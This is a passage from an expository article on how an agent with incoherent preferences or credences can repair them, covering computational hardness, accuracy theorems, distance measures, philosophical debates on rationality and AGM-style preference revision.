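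The single-world repairs are much further away. Becoming certain of both A and B has a distance of 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.56, which is 28 times as far. Becoming certain that only B is true has a distance of 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.6², also 0.56. No single-world repair is closer than these two, so two agents with identical credences could each pick a nearest world and end up with one certain that A is true and the other certain that it is false.

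Hess and Levine prove that the closest repair is unique for squared distance and many other measures. If two coherent points tied for closest, the point halfway between them would also be coherent, and it would be closer. Rankings have no halfway points, so an agent with circular preferences often has several closest rankings.

### Recognising coherent credences

Projecting onto a tetrahedron is easy, but with n basic propositions the solid can have up to 2ⁿ corners. A method that always finds the closest repair could also be used to check whether the agent's credences were already coherent, because the distance would then be zero. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that this problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is NP-complete.

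In an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, an agent has credence 0.8 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in "if A, then B", which in this logic means that A is false or B is true. Since A is false with probability 0.2 and B is true with probability 0.3, the probability that at least one of these holds can't exceed 0.5, so the credences are incoherent.

The problem belongs to NP because coherent credences always have a short proof of coherence. If m credences are coherent, some probability function agrees with all of them while giving positive probability to at most m + 1 worlds. A list of those worlds and their probabilities is enough to check the credences quickly, even if the total number of worlds is huge. The problem is NP-hard because ordinary satisfiability is the special case in which every credence is 1. Finding the closest repair is therefore NP-hard too.

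Estimating the distance to the closest repair is hard even if small errors are allowed. Suppose an agent is certain of m propositions that can't all be true. Every world makes at least one of them false, so coherent credences in them add up to at most m − 1, and the squared distance to the closest repair is at least 1/m. If the propositions could all be true, the distance would be 0. An estimate of the squared distance with an error of less than 1/(2m) would therefore be enough to solve satisfiability.

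Georgakopoulos and colleagues also show that the problem stays NP-complete when each proposition involves at most two basic ones, even though ordinary satisfiability is easy in that case. Their proof starts from the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. This is the same problem as fitting a school's exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once.

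Suppose an observer has credence 1/3 that any given exam is in any given one of the three slots. She is certain that no exam is in two slots, and that two exams with a pupil in common are never in the same slot. If her credences are coherent, the expected number of slots for each exam is 1. Since no exam has more than one slot, each has exactly one in every world with positive probability, so any such world gives a workable timetable. Conversely, if a workable timetable exists, moving the exams in slot 1 to slot 2, those in slot 2 to slot 3 and those in slot 3 to slot 1 gives a second, and repeating the move gives a third. An observer who gives each of these three timetables probability 1/3 has exactly the credences described. Those credences are therefore coherent if and only if a workable timetable exists.

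The observer's certainties are easy to satisfy on their own, because they all hold in a world with no exams. If she were willing to change her other credences, she could assign credence 0 to each exam being in each slot. But it is hard to find out whether she can keep her credences of 1/3.

Many repairs besides the closest one are also hard to find. Any method that always leaves coherent credences unchanged can be used to test whether credences are coherent, which is NP-hard. Methods that always give irreducible repairs are of this kind, because any change to coherent credences could be undone without losing coherence. Greedy repair is fast for preferences because it only has to test for cycles, but for credences the corresponding test is probabilistic satisfiability.

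Changing the measure of distance made the problem easy for preferences with strengths, but it doesn't help with credences. Any reasonable measure gives a distance of zero exactly when the credences are coherent, so a fast method for any such measure would also solve probabilistic satisfiability quickly.

Some cases are still easy. With only twenty basic propositions, there are about a million worlds, so a computer can list them all and find the nearest point by standard optimisation. If the agent's propositions are alternatives of which exactly one must be true, there are only as many worlds as alternatives. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for propositions that each involve at most two basic ones, if the links between the basic propositions form no loops.

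For other cases, Georgakopoulos and colleagues offer a method that in effect searches for a Dutch book. It proposes a stake on each proposition and looks for a world in which the agent would not lose money. If one exists, the method uses it to adjust the stakes and tries again, until it finds a Dutch book or shows that none exists. The number of rounds is polynomial, but each round requires finding the world in which the true propositions have the greatest total weight. This problem, called maximum satisfiability, is also NP-hard, but they consider it a better target for specialised algorithms because it is simpler. Researchers have since written programs for probabilistic satisfiability, and *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) converts its coherence problem, about predictions of how players in a game will act, into this form to use them.

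With the tetrahedron, an agent can avoid the search by checking its credences against the inequalities for the four faces. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) argues that no polynomial-size list of inequalities can be enough in general, even for propositions that combine only two basic ones, unless P = NP, which means that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time method. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) recounts that testing beliefs in a more expressive language for probabilities is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP and may be harder.

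### Greater accuracy in every possible world

The closest repair not only stays near the original credences but also makes them more accurate overall, whichever world is actual. The usual measure of inaccuracy is squared error, also called the Brier score, which adds up (1 − credence)² for every true proposition and credence² for every false one. This total is the squared distance from the agent's point to the corner for the actual world.

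| Actual world | Original: 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | Closest repair: 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | Certain of A and B: 1, 1, 1 | Certain of B alone: 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B true | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0 | 2 |
| Only A true | 1.36 | 1.14 | 2 | 2 |
| Only B true | 0.56 | 0.54 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither true | 1.16 | 1.14 | 3 | 1 |

The closest repair has a lower error than the original credences in all four worlds. Becoming certain of both A and B lowers the error if both are true and raises it in the other three worlds. Becoming certain of B alone lowers the error in two worlds and raises it in the other two. A single-world repair may greatly improve the agent's accuracy, but it is not guaranteed to improve it.

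The closest repair improves on the original point in every world because the line from the repair to the original point and the line from the repair to any corner meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, moving slightly from the repair towards that corner would give a point still inside the solid but closer to the original, so the repair would not be the closest. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the original point to the corner is then at least the squared distance from the repair to the corner plus the squared distance from the original point to the repair. The repair therefore reduces the error in every world by at least its squared distance from the original point, which is 0.02 in the example. The reduction is exactly 0.02 in three worlds and 0.22 in the one where only A is true.

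A Dutch book against the agent has the same pattern. A bookmaker sells it a $1 bet on "A and B" for $0.60 and buys a $1 bet on A from it for $0.40. The agent loses $1.20 if A is true and B is false, and $0.20 otherwise.

De Finetti published this result for squared error in 1974, and James Joyce defended a more general version in 1998 as a reason, unrelated to betting, for credences to obey the laws of probability. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce concedes that some of his earlier conditions on measures of accuracy were not well justified and were stronger than he needed. Predd and colleagues prove the theorem for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if an agent always minimises its expected penalty by reporting its actual credence. Under every such rule, any incoherent credences have a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible world,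 while no alternative to coherent credences does at least as well in every world.

Squared error is proper. Predd and colleagues give the example of a forecaster whose credence in an event is 0.6. Under squared error, she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. If the penalty were the absolute difference between her report and the truth, she would expect 0.48 if she reported 0.6 and 0.47 if she reported 0.65, so she would have a reason to exaggerate.

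The example with A and B shows that the theorem can fail for rules that aren't proper. Measured by plain differences, the original credences have a total error of 1.2 if A and B are both true and 1.8 if neither is. These two errors add up to 3, as they would for any other credences, because each credence's distances from 0 and 1 add up to 1. So no repair can reduce the plain error in both worlds.

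The guarantee also covers only the total penalty. If A is false, raising the credence in A from 0.4 to 0.5 makes that credence less accurate, and the total penalty falls only because the credence in "A and B" improves by more. If the agent cared much more about A than about "A and B", the total might not measure what mattered to it.

Irreducible repairs don't guarantee greater accuracy. The agent could keep its credences in A and B and lower the one in "A and B" to 0.4, but if A and B are both true, this raises its error from 0.56 to 0.76. It could instead raise its credence in A to 0.6 and keep the others, but if only B is true, this also raises its error from 0.56 to 0.76. To be sure of improving its accuracy, the agent has to change its credences in both A and "A and B", although changing either one would make it coherent.

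Other repairs besides the closest one can reduce the squared error in every world, but they must be near it. The difference between a point's squared distances to the original credences and to the repair changes linearly as the point moves. So a repair that is nearer than the original credences to every corner is also nearer to every point inside the solid, including the closest repair. Suppose the agent keeps its credence of 0.8 in B and adopts a single credence for both A and "A and B". Only values between about 0.490 and 0.510 reduce its error in all four worlds. If an agent's credences are only slightly incoherent, any repair that reduces its error in every world therefore changes them only slightly.

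Finding such a repair is NP-hard as well. No other credences do at least as well as coherent ones in every world, so a method that always found such a repair would have to leave coherent credences unchanged, and would therefore also test whether credences are coherent. An agent that lacks the computing power for the search might settle for becoming less incoherent. The theorem guarantees only some improvement in accuracy, so how much coherence improves real forecasts is an empirical question.

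### Squared distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Every proper scoring rule has its own measure of distance, and different measures can lead to different repairs. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares two such measures using the example of Amira, an influenza expert who has credence 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019 and credence 0.1 that it will not. Pettigrew suggests that Amira should adopt the closest repair, a policy philosophers call minimal mutilation.

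By squared distance, the closest coherent credences are 0.7 and 0.3. Generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence gives about 0.83 and 0.17 instead. For an original credence q and a new credence p, this measure is

p ln(p/q) − p + q

added up over all the propositions. Squared distance adds the same amount to both of Amira's credences, here 0.2. Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies both by the same factor, here 1/0.6, and so preserves the ratio between them. Amira considered a pandemic in 2019 five times as probable as no pandemic that year, and she still does after the second repair. After the first, she considers it only 2⅓ times as probable.

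The binary version of Kullback–Leibler divergence that Hess and Levine discuss also counts the change in 1 minus each credence. It would give Amira 0.75 and 0.25. Someone who buys vaccines only if the probability of a pandemic is at least 0.8 would buy them after only one of these three repairs.

Neither of Pettigrew's measures always gives the more cautious repair. When credences in a proposition and its negation add up to less than 1, as Amira's do, minimizing squared distance leaves the agent less confident in the more probable of the two than minimizing Kullback–Leibler divergence does. When they add up to more than 1, the reverse is true.

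The theorem of Predd and colleagues doesn't settle which measure to use, because the repaired credences are guaranteed to improve only under the scoring rule that matches the measure. Minimising generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence changes the agent's credences from 0.4 in A, 0.8 in B and 0.6 in "A and B" to about 0.49, 0.8 and 0.49. The matching scoring rule gives the new credences a lower penalty than the original ones in all four worlds. But if A and B are both true, the new credences have a squared error of 0.5604, slightly worse than the original 0.56.

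To choose between the measures, Pettigrew compares how they behave when several people pool their credences. His other expert, Benito, has credence 0.2 in a pandemic in 2019 and 0.6 in its negation. If the two experts each repair their own credences by squared distance and then take a simple average, they get 0.5 and 0.5. They get the same answer if they average first. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, repairing first gives about 0.54 and 0.46, but averaging first gives 0.5 and 0.5. Pettigrew proves that the order doesn't matter for this divergence if the experts use geometric averages, which multiply credences and take a root. Experts who already have a reason to prefer one kind of average therefore have a reason to prefer the matching measure of distance.

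The choice of measure can also determine whether the agent still treats something as possible. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and an agent has credences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 that each will win. Subtracting 0.2 from each credence would make the total 1 but leave the third candidate with −0.1. The closest repair by squared distance therefore gives the third candidate 0 and subtracts 0.25 from the other two, leaving 0.55 and 0.45. The closest repair by Kullback–Leibler divergence divides all three credences by 1.6, giving 0.5, about 0.44 and about 0.06. An agent that chose squared distance would be certain that the third candidate will lose. If it then learned in the standard way, by multiplying its credence in each candidate by a factor that depends on the evidence, its credence in the third candidate would stay at 0 whatever the polls showed.

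## Philosophical arguments: does coherence say which attitude to give up?

### Wide-scope and narrow-scope requirements

The coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one can restore coherence by reversing any one of these preferences, and the three repairs are equally close to her original preferences. Philosophers have asked whether the requirements of rationality determine which preference she should give up. The answer depends partly on how they word those requirements.

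The philosopher John Broome words coherence requirements with wide scope. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) explain in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, he holds that rationality requires of you that, if you believe you ought to do something, you intend to do it. A narrow-scope version would put the "if" first, so that if you believe you ought to do something, rationality requires of you that you intend to do it. You can meet the wide-scope requirement either by forming the intention or by dropping the belief, whereas the narrow-scope version requires you to form the intention.

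A wide-scope requirement of transitivity forbids the coffee drinker from preferring one lump to two and two to three without also preferring one to three. She can comply by coming to prefer one lump to three, or by giving up either of her existing preferences. The requirement does not favour any of these changes over the others.

A narrow-scope requirement does not settle which preference she should give up, although it seems to offer more guidance. Since she prefers one lump to two and two to three, it requires her to prefer one to three. But she also prefers three to one, so the same reasoning requires her to prefer two to one (because she prefers two to three and three to one) and three to two (because she prefers three to one and one to two). If she met all three requirements, she would prefer one lump to three, three to two, and two to one, which reverses the original cycle. If she met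 only the first, her preferences would be coherent and the other two requirements would no longer apply, but she could equally well have started with either of those.

Niko Kolodny defended narrow-scope requirements in *Why Be Rational?* (2005). In a later reply to Broome (2007), he argued that scope matters little for requirements on an agent's state at a single moment. Someone with no preference between one lump and two satisfies the wide-scope requirement of transitivity, while the narrow-scope one doesn't apply to her, but the same combinations of preferences violate both requirements.

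Kolodny thinks scope matters more for requirements on process, which govern how an agent should change its attitudes over time. Suppose a patient believes she ought to see a doctor but does not intend to. She can reason from the belief to the intention. It would be odd for her to reason from lacking the intention to dropping the belief, and Kolodny denies that anyone can reason from the absence of an attitude. Under a wide-scope process requirement, forming the intention and dropping the belief would be equally good.

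In the doctor case, this gives a clear direction for the repair. The sugar cycle gives no such direction, because every preference in it conflicts with the other two in the same way. To know which one to give up, the coffee drinker needs information from outside the cycle, such as a judgement that one preference rests on a mistake.

### Is there a reason to be coherent?

Kolodny also doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. Suppose someone believes, on no good grounds, that he ought to insult his neighbour. If rationality then requires him to intend the insult, and there is always a reason to do what rationality requires, his belief alone gives him a reason to insult his neighbour. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is implausible, so Kolodny denies that there is always a reason to do what rationality requires.

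The sugar cycle makes the problem worse. If narrow-scope transitivity gave reasons, the coffee drinker's preferences would give her reasons to prefer one lump to three, three to two, and two to one, which would reverse every preference she has. Wide-scope requirements don't have this result, because a reason to avoid a combination of preferences isn't a reason to hold any particular preference.

*Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* describes the view that there are no reasons to be rational as increasingly popular, and reports that Broome, who once opposed it, had come close to accepting it. The paper defends a limited claim against this view, that anyone who treats reasons as basic, and doesn't try to derive them from facts about rationality, should accept that there are reasons to be rational.

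If Kolodny is right, we still need to explain why incoherence feels like something to fix. He and T. M. Scanlon favour the transparency account, on which the pressure to fix it comes from the reasons an agent believes it has for particular attitudes. Way, in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, agrees that rationality seems to have no authority of its own on this account. He argues that it may still have some on a rival account, on which being rational means responding to subjective reasons, roughly the considerations that favour an attitude given what the agent believes.

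An agent that repaired its preferences arbitrarily, by adopting a random ranking, would gain all the value of coherence if coherence were valuable in itself. But if incoherence matters only as a sign that some preference lacks good reasons, a random ranking may remove the sign without correcting the mistake, or may add new mistakes.

An agent that consults its reasons may also change more than coherence requires. The coffee drinker might decide that what matters is her enjoyment of sweetness, and that each lump adds to it even if she can't taste the difference one lump makes. She would then rank three lumps first, two second and one last. This reverses two of her preferences when reversing one would have been enough, so it is neither a closest repair nor an irreducible one, but it may be the ranking she has most reason to adopt.

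Repairing preferences by looking to what is really better can also leave an agent with almost no preferences. Nissan-Rozen's *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) considers an agent that accepts transitivity, finds that its preferences violate it, and believes that some options are better than others independently of what it prefers. It seems reasonable that these beliefs should influence how the agent restores transitivity. The paper shows that if this influence meets two conditions and there are infinitely many options, the agent must end up indifferent between all but two of them.

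Infinitely many options are common in decision theory, because even two prizes can make infinitely many gambles, each with different odds. The result doesn't cover the coffee drinker, who has only three options. An agent it does cover could reject one of the two conditions. But if the agent accepts both, respecting its beliefs about what is better leaves it with coherent attitudes but hardly any preferences.

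### What reasoning can and cannot reach

An agent that knew which preference to give up might still be unable to give it up by reasoning. Broome distinguishes rationality, which concerns how attitudes fit together at one time, from reasoning, a conscious process of forming new attitudes from existing ones by following rules. He asks whether reasoning can make someone rational, and Dietrich and colleagues formulate this question mathematically.

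In their model, an agent has a set of attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions and preferences. A theory of rationality specifies which sets are fully rational. A reasoning rule adds one conclusion attitude if the agent has all of the rule's premise attitudes. For example, someone who intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing can form an intention to undress. The agent keeps applying its rules until they add nothing new. Rules never remove an attitude, because Broome holds that conscious reasoning can't end in the absence of one. They also never take the absence of an attitude as a premise, because his account appears to rule that out too.

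The model distinguishes three main types of requirement.

| Type | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closedness | If you hold certain attitudes, hold a certain further one | Transitivity |
| Consistency | Do not hold all of certain attitudes together | No cycles |
| Completeness | Hold at least one of certain attitudes | Compare every pair of options |

A set of rules achieves a requirement if an agent who follows the rules ends up satisfying the requirement, whatever attitudes the agent began with. Attitudes are consistent if an agent could hold them all, perhaps with others added, and be fully rational. Rules preserve consistency if they never turn consistent attitudes into inconsistent ones.

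The first theorem is that, for any theory of rationality, some set of rules achieves every closedness requirement of the theory and preserves consistency. The proof supplies one rule for each closedness requirement. If the agent's attitudes are consistent, they are part of some fully rational set. That set already contains everything the rules could add, so the agent's attitudes stay within it and remain consistent.

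The second theorem is that no set of rules achieves any consistency requirement. An agent that begins with all the forbidden attitudes will still have them after reasoning, because the rules only add attitudes.

The coffee drinker shows how these two results fit together. Reasoning by transitivity completes coherent preferences correctly but makes circular ones worse. The drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. From the first two preferences, she concludes that she prefers one lump to three, which conflicts with the third. Reasoning the same way from the other two pairs of preferences, she concludes that she prefers two lumps to one and three to two. She now prefers each amount to each of the others, and another round of reasoning makes her prefer each amount to itself. Her preferences are transitive, but she has nine instead of three, and they conflict for every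 pair of different amounts.

The third theorem concerns completeness. For any theory, some set of rules achieves all the completeness requirements, but only by including rules such as "always prefer tea to juice". If an agent already prefers juice to coffee and coffee to tea, this rule creates a cycle. Dietrich and colleagues call an attitude falsifiable if adding it would make some consistent set of attitudes inconsistent. They prove that rules that preserve consistency cannot achieve a completeness requirement if every attitude that would satisfy it is falsifiable. In plausible theories, almost all attitudes are falsifiable.

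A fourth theorem extends this to requirements of the form "if you hold these attitudes, hold at least one of those". Some set of rules achieves all of a theory's requirements of this form. But call an attitude falsifiable given the premises if adding it would make some consistent set containing those premises inconsistent. Rules that preserve consistency cannot achieve a requirement if every attitude that would satisfy it is falsifiable in this sense.

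Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two identical bales of hay, faces a requirement of this kind. Broome proposes that the ass can have one rule for going left and another for going right, and is free to choose which to apply. Dietrich and colleagues reply that nothing in reasoning stops it from applying both rules, and that it then can't drop either intention by reasoning. The coffee drinker similarly needs to adopt exactly one of her three closest rankings.

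A fifth theorem shows that every theory of rationality combines requirements of the form "an agent that holds every attitude in one set must hold at least one attitude in another." If the second set is empty, this is a consistency requirement, and if it has one member, it is a closedness requirement. The earlier theorems therefore apply to the parts of any theory, however its defenders state it.

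None of the fast repairs for preferences counts as reasoning in this sense. Greedy repair rejects preferences. Topological sort only adds them, but it has to find an option that no remaining option beats, so it uses the absence of a preference as a premise. An agent that stores its preferences as a list and can delete entries doesn't face these limits. A person doesn't face them either if conscious reasoning can start or end with an absence, and Dietrich and colleagues grant that the difficulty then disappears.

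Broome thinks that automatic processes normally stop people from believing contradictions. Dietrich and colleagues suggest ways reasoning could help these processes. Reasoning might remove the grounds for an attitude, so that the attitude fades. It might produce a new attitude that stops an old one from being renewed, as a belief that the sun is out might displace a belief that it is raining. Or an attitude formed consciously might crowd out an unconscious one. In each case, a process outside the agent's conscious control removes the attitude. That process may depend little on how well supported the attitude was or how much the agent cared about it.

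### Does an incoherent agent value everything alike?

The researcher Katja Grace has questioned whether an incoherent agent has any more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent. A money pump costs the agent money, which it values, but the agent considered every trade an improvement. Grace asks why the agent should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

Grace further argues that incoherent preferences can leave an agent implicitly valuing everything alike. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It has ten apples, sells one for $2, then buys two for $1 each, and now has eleven. It was indifferent to every trade, so by its own standards ten apples are worth the same as eleven, and by repetition the same as a thousand. It can also buy an apple for $1 and sell it for $2, so any amount of money is worth the same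 as any other. The problem spreads to other goods, since a loaf of bread worth $2 to the agent is worth both one apple and two. Such an agent can say that becoming coherent would be an improvement, but it can say the same of becoming less coherent. Grace compares this to logic, where everything follows from a contradiction.

If this were right, an incoherent agent would lose nothing by its own standards from an arbitrary repair, since no ranking would be worse than any other. But Grace cautions that the incoherence might be confined to a region. It often is for preferences between separate options. Consider a variant of the five-option agent that prefers the earlier letter in every pair, except that it prefers D to B. B, C and D form a cycle, but the agent prefers A to every other option and every other option to E, so no chain of preferences leads from E back up to A. The agent may implicitly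 value B, C and D alike, but it still ranks all three below A and above E.

For the original five-option agent, by contrast, the single stray preference for E over A puts all five options on one cycle, so Grace's argument applies to all of them. How far the confusion spreads therefore depends on which options the cycles connect, and a preference between two distant options can connect many.

Money can extend the cycle to anything the coffee drinker would trade for it. If she will pay a cent for each swap she prefers, her preferences lead from a cup of coffee and $10 to the same cup and $9.97, and on down for as long as she will pay. But if her preferences about sugar are so slight that she would never pay to satisfy them, money stays outside the cycle.

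The argument also assumes that the agent will use transitivity to conclude that the two ends of a chain of trades are worth the same, but an agent with circular preferences doesn't obey transitivity. Asked directly, the coffee drinker prefers the cup and $10 to the same cup and $9.97. Grace herself observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time.

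The coffee drinker can therefore have a reason to escape the cycle if she gives more weight to this direct comparison than to the chain of swaps. The reason comes from her stable preference for having more money. Every coherent ranking of the three cups would satisfy that preference equally well, so it supports becoming coherent but not any particular repair. Her preferences outside the cycle were never in conflict, so Grace's argument does not justify changing them.

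### Repair by redescription

An agent can also become coherent by redescribing its options, without changing any of its choices. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home.

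These preferences form a cycle but don't seem irrational. The cycle disappears if staying at home is really two outcomes, one where Maurice has been a coward and one where he hasn't. He ranks staying home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying home as a coward.

Broome noticed that the same method can make any preferences coherent. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" count as different outcomes, the agent can rank the first above B, B above C, and C above the second. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each when he sees it next to another. Redescribing Herb's outcomes in this way makes his preferences as coherent as Maurice's.

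Redescribing every option seems to avoid the hard search for a closest ranking, but the agent learns nothing about how each original option compares with the others overall. Each of the five options A, B, C, D and E becomes four, one for each alternative it could be paired with, which makes twenty in total. The agent's ten comparisons then have no options in common, so they can't form a cycle. The agent can give the preferred option in each pair a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0, which takes one step per comparison and reverses none of them. But it can't use these utilities to choose if someone offers it A, B and E together. If every pattern of pairwise choices counts as coherent, knowing that an agent is coherent doesn't help predict how it will choose.

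Broome's remedy is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, while the name of the other company on Herb's list presumably isn't. This gives coherence some content again, but coherence alone can't settle whether preferences form a cycle, because someone must first judge which preferences are reasonable.

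Filipović argues that this judgement is hard to make without circular reasoning. Suppose Maurice would feel silly staying home to watch a documentary about mountains after turning down a mountaineering trip. To decide whether the silliness makes staying home a different outcome, we need to know whether it makes the outcome worse, which depends on whether it is rational for Maurice to care about it. If feeling silly is enough to make the outcome different, it is unclear why Herb's dislike of certain comparisons isn't. Filipović suggests abandoning fine redescription and accepting that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

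In *One path to coherence*, the forum author porby considers how an agent could redescribe its own preferences. An agent whose preferences cycle among three states of the world can't use them to find the right repair, because if they contained an answer there would be no cycle. It could instead adopt a utility function that preserves its existing behaviour by making its preferences conditional on the situation. The model for this is an ideal predictor, which only predicts what comes next given its input. It has a utility function over its own outputs, conditional on its inputs, and is indifferent to what happens in the world.

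For a system trained to predict, porby considers this the simplest route to coherence, since most of its preferences are already conditional. It looks much less attractive for humans, because a person's preferences about the world depend on one another. Making one cycle conditional could require making many other preferences conditional too, in ways the person would probably not endorse. Maurice's redescription arguably expresses what he cared about all along, but an agent that used to care about the three states themselves and now cares only about responding to them in a certain way has changed its values, even though it behaves the same. Whether this is a faithful repair depends on whether a repair should preserve behaviour or values.

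If the coffee drinker counts "one lump when the alternative is two" and "one lump when the alternative is three" as different outcomes, she is coherent, but the money pump still works because she will pay for every swap. As porby acknowledges, conditional preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms without stopping the agent from losing resources. Agents with coherent preferences about the world would tend to keep more of what they have, and so survive longer or control more of their environment. That would give any coherent ranking of the three cups an advantage over the redescribed cycle, but it wouldn't favour the rankings closest to her original preferences.

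## Competing accounts of what a faithful repair preserves

### Why counting changes may mislead

The repair closest to the original preferences is a natural candidate for a faithful one, though measuring closeness by the number of preferences reversed gives a preference between two brands of salt the same weight as a preference between two careers.

The count also depends on how finely the agent divides its options. Suppose the coffee drinker, who prefers one lump to two, two to three and three to one, can have her one-lump coffee in a red cup or a blue one, and slightly prefers the red. She now has two preferences for one lump over two, and two for three lumps over one, but still only one for two lumps over three. The three-way tie is gone, and the only closest ranking reverses her preference for two lumps over three. It puts three lumps first, one lump next (red, then blue) and two lumps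 last. Adding the choice of cup has determined which preference she gives up, even though her feelings about sugar haven't changed.

Lists of beliefs have the same problem. *Towards a Principle-based Framework for Repair Selection in Inconsistent Knowledge Bases* (Jabbour, Ma and Raddaoui, 2024) studies collections of statements that a computer system treats as true. A repair there removes statements until the rest are consistent, and no removed statement can be put back without making them inconsistent again. Suppose the collection contains "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open". Each repair keeps one statement. If someone adds "it is false that the shop is not open", counting the statements kept favours the repair on which the shop is open, though the new statement only repeats the first in other words.

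Counting often leaves ties as well. Jabbour and colleagues tested their methods on 46,603 facts about American healthcare professionals and added rules such as a limit on the number of physicians at one location. The conflicts fell into 1,888 separate groups, with 36,489 largest repairs in total, or about 19 per group. Even a largest repair of the whole collection discarded 30% of the facts, leaving 32,516.

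### Giving up what is least firmly held

AGM theory is a standard theory of belief revision in philosophy and computer science, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. One way to apply it is to rank beliefs by entrenchment, or how reluctant the agent is to give each one up. Suppose a shopper believes that it is Monday and that the shop opens on Mondays, then finds the door locked at noon. Dropping either belief would remove the conflict, so counting the beliefs dropped doesn't determine which one to give up. If she has just looked at a calendar, her belief about the day is more entrenched, so she gives up the one about opening hours.

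In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner extend the theory to preferences. In their example, a streaming service believes a user prefers arthouse films to biopics and biopics to comedies. The user then reports preferring comedies to arthouse films. The service must accept this, which leaves it three rankings to choose from.

| New ranking | Old comparisons reversed | Old comparisons kept |
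|---|---|---|
| Comedy, arthouse, biopic | 2 | Arthouse over biopic |
| Biopic, comedy, arthouse | 2 | Biopic over comedy |
| Comedy, biopic, arthouse | 3 | None |

Haret and Wallner adapt six AGM principles to preference revision. The revised preferences must include the new information. If it doesn't conflict with the old preferences, the agent simply adds it. The result must be coherent if the new information is, and mustn't depend on the wording of the preferences. The last two principles concern new information that arrives in two parts. If the second part is compatible with the result of revising by the first, adding it to that result must give the same preferences as revising by both parts at once.

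The philosopher Hans Rott argued in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* (2000) that the theory does not minimise change, although many people think it requires the smallest possible change. Haret and Wallner's version of the principles makes this easy to see. They describe a "drastic" measure of distance, on which every ranking other than the original is equally far from it. An agent that uses this measure keeps everything if the new information fits its old preferences, and otherwise keeps only the new information. This satisfies all six principles. If the service had ranked a thousand films, one conflicting report from the user would erase the other 499,499 comparisons, and the service could fill the gaps in any way. The principles therefore permit something very close to an arbitrary repair.

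Measuring distance by reversals excludes that result but leaves the service with two rankings tied for closest. Haret and Wallner prove that no set of comparisons fits those two and no others. The only comparison they share is comedy over arthouse, which also holds in the third, more distant ranking. The same problem arises for every measure that meets four conditions, including that it treats all options alike and counts a ranking with fewer reversals as closer.

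They therefore propose a second method, based on Amartya Sen's suggestion that an agent settle conflicts among its preferences by consulting its preferences about those preferences. The agent ranks the comparisons between neighbouring options by how firmly it holds them. It starts with the new information and every old comparison that isn't on a cycle with it, then greedily adds the comparisons between neighbours, from firmest to weakest. If the user feels more strongly about arthouse over biopic than about biopic over comedy, the result is comedy, arthouse, biopic.

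Going by firmness settles the tie, but it can reverse many of the agent's original preferences. Suppose the five-option agent originally ranked the options A B C D E and must accept, as new information, a preference for E over A. Every preference between neighbouring options is then part of a cycle, and the agent gives up the one it holds least firmly.

| Weakest comparison | Result | Reversals among the ten preferences |
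|---|---|---|
| A over B | B C D E A | 3 |
| B over C | C D E A B | 5 |
| C over D | D E A B C | 5 |
| D over E | E A B C D | 3 |

If the agent's weakest comparison is in the middle of the ranking, it also loses several preferences that it may have held firmly, such as A over D.

Haret and Wallner present four principles for this method and state that an agent satisfies them exactly when it revises by firmness. This is true for three options but not for four. Suppose the service ranks arthouse, biopic, comedy and drama in that order, and the user reports preferring drama to arthouse. A service that always picks a closest ranking, and breaks ties by a fixed list, could adopt biopic, drama, arthouse, comedy. That policy satisfies all four principles, but revision by firmness never produces this ranking, because revision by firmness gives up only one comparison between neighbours and this ranking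 requires giving up two. The principles therefore allow an agent either to minimise reversals or to revise by firmness, and choosing between these needs another argument.

The method also requires the agent to supply a strict order of firmness, with no ties or cycles. An agent whose preferences are incoherent may be unable to do this, because her attitudes about those preferences may be incoherent too. If the coffee drinker holds her three preferences equally firmly, the method helps her no more than counting did.

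### Keeping only the comparisons that pass a test

An agent could also set aside all the conflicting comparisons and keep only the rest. Nishimura (2018) proposes a way to do this in *The transitive core*. He imagines an observer who sees a person choose between every pair of options. The person has a true, coherent ranking but sometimes mistakenly chooses against it, and the observer wants to infer as much of that ranking as the choices support.

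The observer tests each comparison against every third option. X ranks at least as high as Y in the transitive core if two conditions hold for every option Z:

- if the person likes Z at least as much as X, she likes Z at least as much as Y;
- if she likes Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.

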